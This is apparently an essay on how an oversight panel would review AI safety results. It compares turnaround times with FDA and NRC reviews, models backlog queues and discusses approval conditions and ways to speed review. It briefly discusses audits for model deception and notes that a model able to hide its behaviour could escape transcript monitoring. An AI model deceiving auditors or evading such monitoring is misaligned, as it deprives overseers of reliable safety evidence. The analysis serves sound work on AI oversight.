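| METR, sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days from the date of the first version to publication |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, August risk report | About two months |
| METR, speed of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks on site, then one week to publish |
| Barrett and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case | Three months, part-time |
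| FDA, Special 510(k) | Generally 30 days |
| FDA, ordinary 510(k) | 90 days, not counting waits for the company's answers |
| FDA, premarket approval | 180 days, or longer with outside advisers |
| NRC, licence amendment | The agency has traditionally aimed to finish most within a year |

The AI reviews took no longer than most of the regulators' reviews. The difficulty is that their answers go out of date quickly. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so its owner can plan a modification a year ahead. Google DeepMind's safety case was meant to last four months, and if models are now improving twice as fast, a similar case written today might last two months.

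Part of the delay is avoidable. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks put in 78 person-days. If they worked full time, they could do the same work in 13 working days. Interviews and requests for data would be harder to speed up.

The reviewers' effort is harder to reduce. In the invented laboratory, the panel spends one working day on each result. If the panel has six members, reviewing a safety case as thoroughly as Barrett and colleagues did would take 13 of its 20 monthly places. METR's November assessment took nearly 140 person-days, which would take 23 places. A panel that approved the laboratory's overall safety assessment before each release would have little time for anything else that month.

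### Thirty results for twenty places

So far the laboratory has sent 15 of its 1,000 monthly results to the panel. Suppose the criteria turn out to select 3% instead of 1.5%, because the safety office is more cautious than expected. The panel then receives 30 results a month for 20 places, and the backlog grows by ten every month:

backlog after *m* months = (30 − 20) × *m*

wait for a new arrival = backlog / 20 months.

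After six months, 60 results are waiting for review, and a new one will wait three months. After a year, 120 are waiting and the delay is six months. By then the laboratory may have replaced the model the result describes.

Queues form even when the panel has enough places on average. If results arrive at random and each review takes exactly one day, the average wait before a review starts is *ρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*)) working days, where *ρ* is the share of places in use. At 15 results a month, *ρ* is 0.75 and the average wait is 1.5 days. At 19 it is 9.5 days. At 20 it grows without limit, because the panel has no spare places to clear a backlog. Real waits would be longer, because results tend to cluster before a release.

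The panel would probably give up its audits of the lower tier first, because they only fill the five places left spare when 15 results arrived, and no release is waiting on them. After that, it would have to either narrow the criteria for prior approval or lower its standard of review.

Suppose three of the 30 results (10%) contain an error, and a full day's review finds half of such errors.

- If the safety office tightens its selection and sends only 20, dropping ten at random, the panel examines two of the three errors and finds one.
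- If the panel reviews all 30 in the same 20 days, each gets five hours and 20 minutes instead of eight. If its chance of finding an error falls in proportion, to a third, it again finds one.

Two errors remain in use either way, but after the shortened reviews both have the panel's approval, so people will rely on them more heavily. If a typical error takes six hours to find, reviewers will find none in the shortened reviews. Sending fewer results is better, as long as the office drops the least important ones and says openly that it has raised the threshold for review.

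The threshold for sending results may rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Staff who know that sending a result means a three-month wait will start to decide close calls against sending, and each written reason will look sensible on its own. To clear the backlog of 60 within six months while keeping up with new results, the office would have to cut the number it sends from 30 a month to 10.

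Evidence from drug approval suggests that deadlines also affect reviewers. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Reviewers of AI safety results could also respond to deadlines by letting AI do the reviewing. Pistillo and colleagues describe people inside AI companies already facing a choice between rubber-stamping agents' work and passing the review to more agents. They add that each further step of automation makes waiting for a person a greater disadvantage, so the pressure on a slow panel would grow as the laboratory's agents improved.

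### What approval depends on

Extra staff would shorten the queue, but reviewers also need a reliable way to judge the results. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the data to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's version works because several conditions hold for medicines, and that the most advanced AI meets them poorly. They were writing about AI models and companies, so the right-hand column below extends their conditions to individual safety results.

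| Condition | Medicines | AI safety results |
|---|---|---|
| A product that holds still | A molecule stays the same after approval | A score belongs to one version of a model with one set of tools |
| Agreed tests | Established measures exist for known dangers, such as liver damage | Tests of narrow skills are fairly mature, but tests for deception aren't |
| Outcome data | Side effects are often common enough to count | Minor incidents are on record, but no catastrophes |
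| Testing that outsiders can see | Companies register a drug before testing it on people | A developer can run a test many times in private |
| A manageable number of companies | Few work on any one disease | Only a few build the most capable models |

Results vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. The laboratory's new AI grader meets most of them, because the panel can keep both graders unchanged, run them on the same answers and see the difference within a day. The chemical weapons score is reasonably close to meeting them, because it comes from a fixed test of a fixed model and is far below the threshold.

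The audit that found no deception is the result least suited to the panel's review. Experts don't agree on a test for deception, a new memory tool might change the model's behaviour, and nobody has data on how often models that pass such audits go on to deceive people in ways that matter. The release depends most on this audit, but the panel would be quickest and most reliable on results that matter less.

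Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that some outcome data could exist. A panel could check how often models that passed an audit misbehaved in real work. This would help with recklessness, which leaves traces in transcripts, but much less with a model that hides its behaviour well.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. Regulation itself created some of the conditions that drug approval depends on. Outsiders can see drug trials partly because the law makes companies register them, and the FDA's testing standards developed together with pharmacology and statistics. A panel could likewise require the laboratory to register each safety test before running it. Approval, unlike advice, also gives companies an incentive to stay on good terms with the regulator. That incentive is strong for a drug company with new products on the way, and it would be stronger for an AI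 developer that releases several models a year.

They also point out that the main cost of approval for medicines is the experiments that come before the decision. For AI safety research, the wait for a decision may be the larger burden. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues trained and scored a model in well under a day, so a three-month wait for a panel would be many times longer than the research. The comparison with the FDA therefore understates how much AI developers would resent a slow reviewer.

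### Ways to shorten the queue

The panel could review fewer, larger packages. Suppose reviewers spend half of each one-day review learning how the model and the test work. If the laboratory groups 30 results into five packages of six that share a model and a test, each package takes half a day of learning and three days of checking. The total falls from 30 days to 17.5, which fits within the month. Reviewers would also be more likely to notice an assumption that all six results share. But one bad result would hold up the other five, so a panel under pressure may be reluctant to reject a package.

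Agreeing methods in advance, as the FDA does when it authorises a plan for future changes, would take routine results out of the queue. If ten of the 30 came from a test protocol the panel had already approved, 20 would remain, which would still fill every place. Assurance 2.0 similarly allows safety arguments to use reusable "theories", each of which explains a method and the conditions under which it is valid, so that a reviewer only has to check whether the conditions hold. Google DeepMind's safety case didn't cite any such theories, and the reviewers had to examine its reasoning from scratch.

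A panel can also save time by turning away incomplete submissions before analysing them. Barrett and colleagues wrote that many of their final objections had occurred to them when they first read the case. With closer contact, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing information before spending months on analysis. In the invented laboratory, a half-hour check that a result comes with its raw data, model version and intended use would keep incomplete work from taking a full day. Urgent safety fixes could go to the front of the queue. The NRC has an emergency route for amendments when waiting would force a plant to shut down or cut its power.

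Standing panels would help most by adding review capacity. Two panels of the same size, each taking 15 results a month, would bring the average wait back to a day and a half and restore the places for auditing lower-tier results. Permanent reviewers wouldn't need a new team's background reading and practice, and in the safety case review the more experienced readers spotted more problems at the start. Some could work inside the company, as a METR team now does at Anthropic, and follow a result before it was finished.

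Such panels need people who understand frontier models well enough to find what the developer missed, and developers want to hire the same people. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic. That person received an offer and declined it, and METR had the work reviewed by a colleague who had no conflict of interest. A standing panel would regularly face such conflicts, so its members would need pay competitive with the developers' and a waiting period before joining a developer whose results they had judged.
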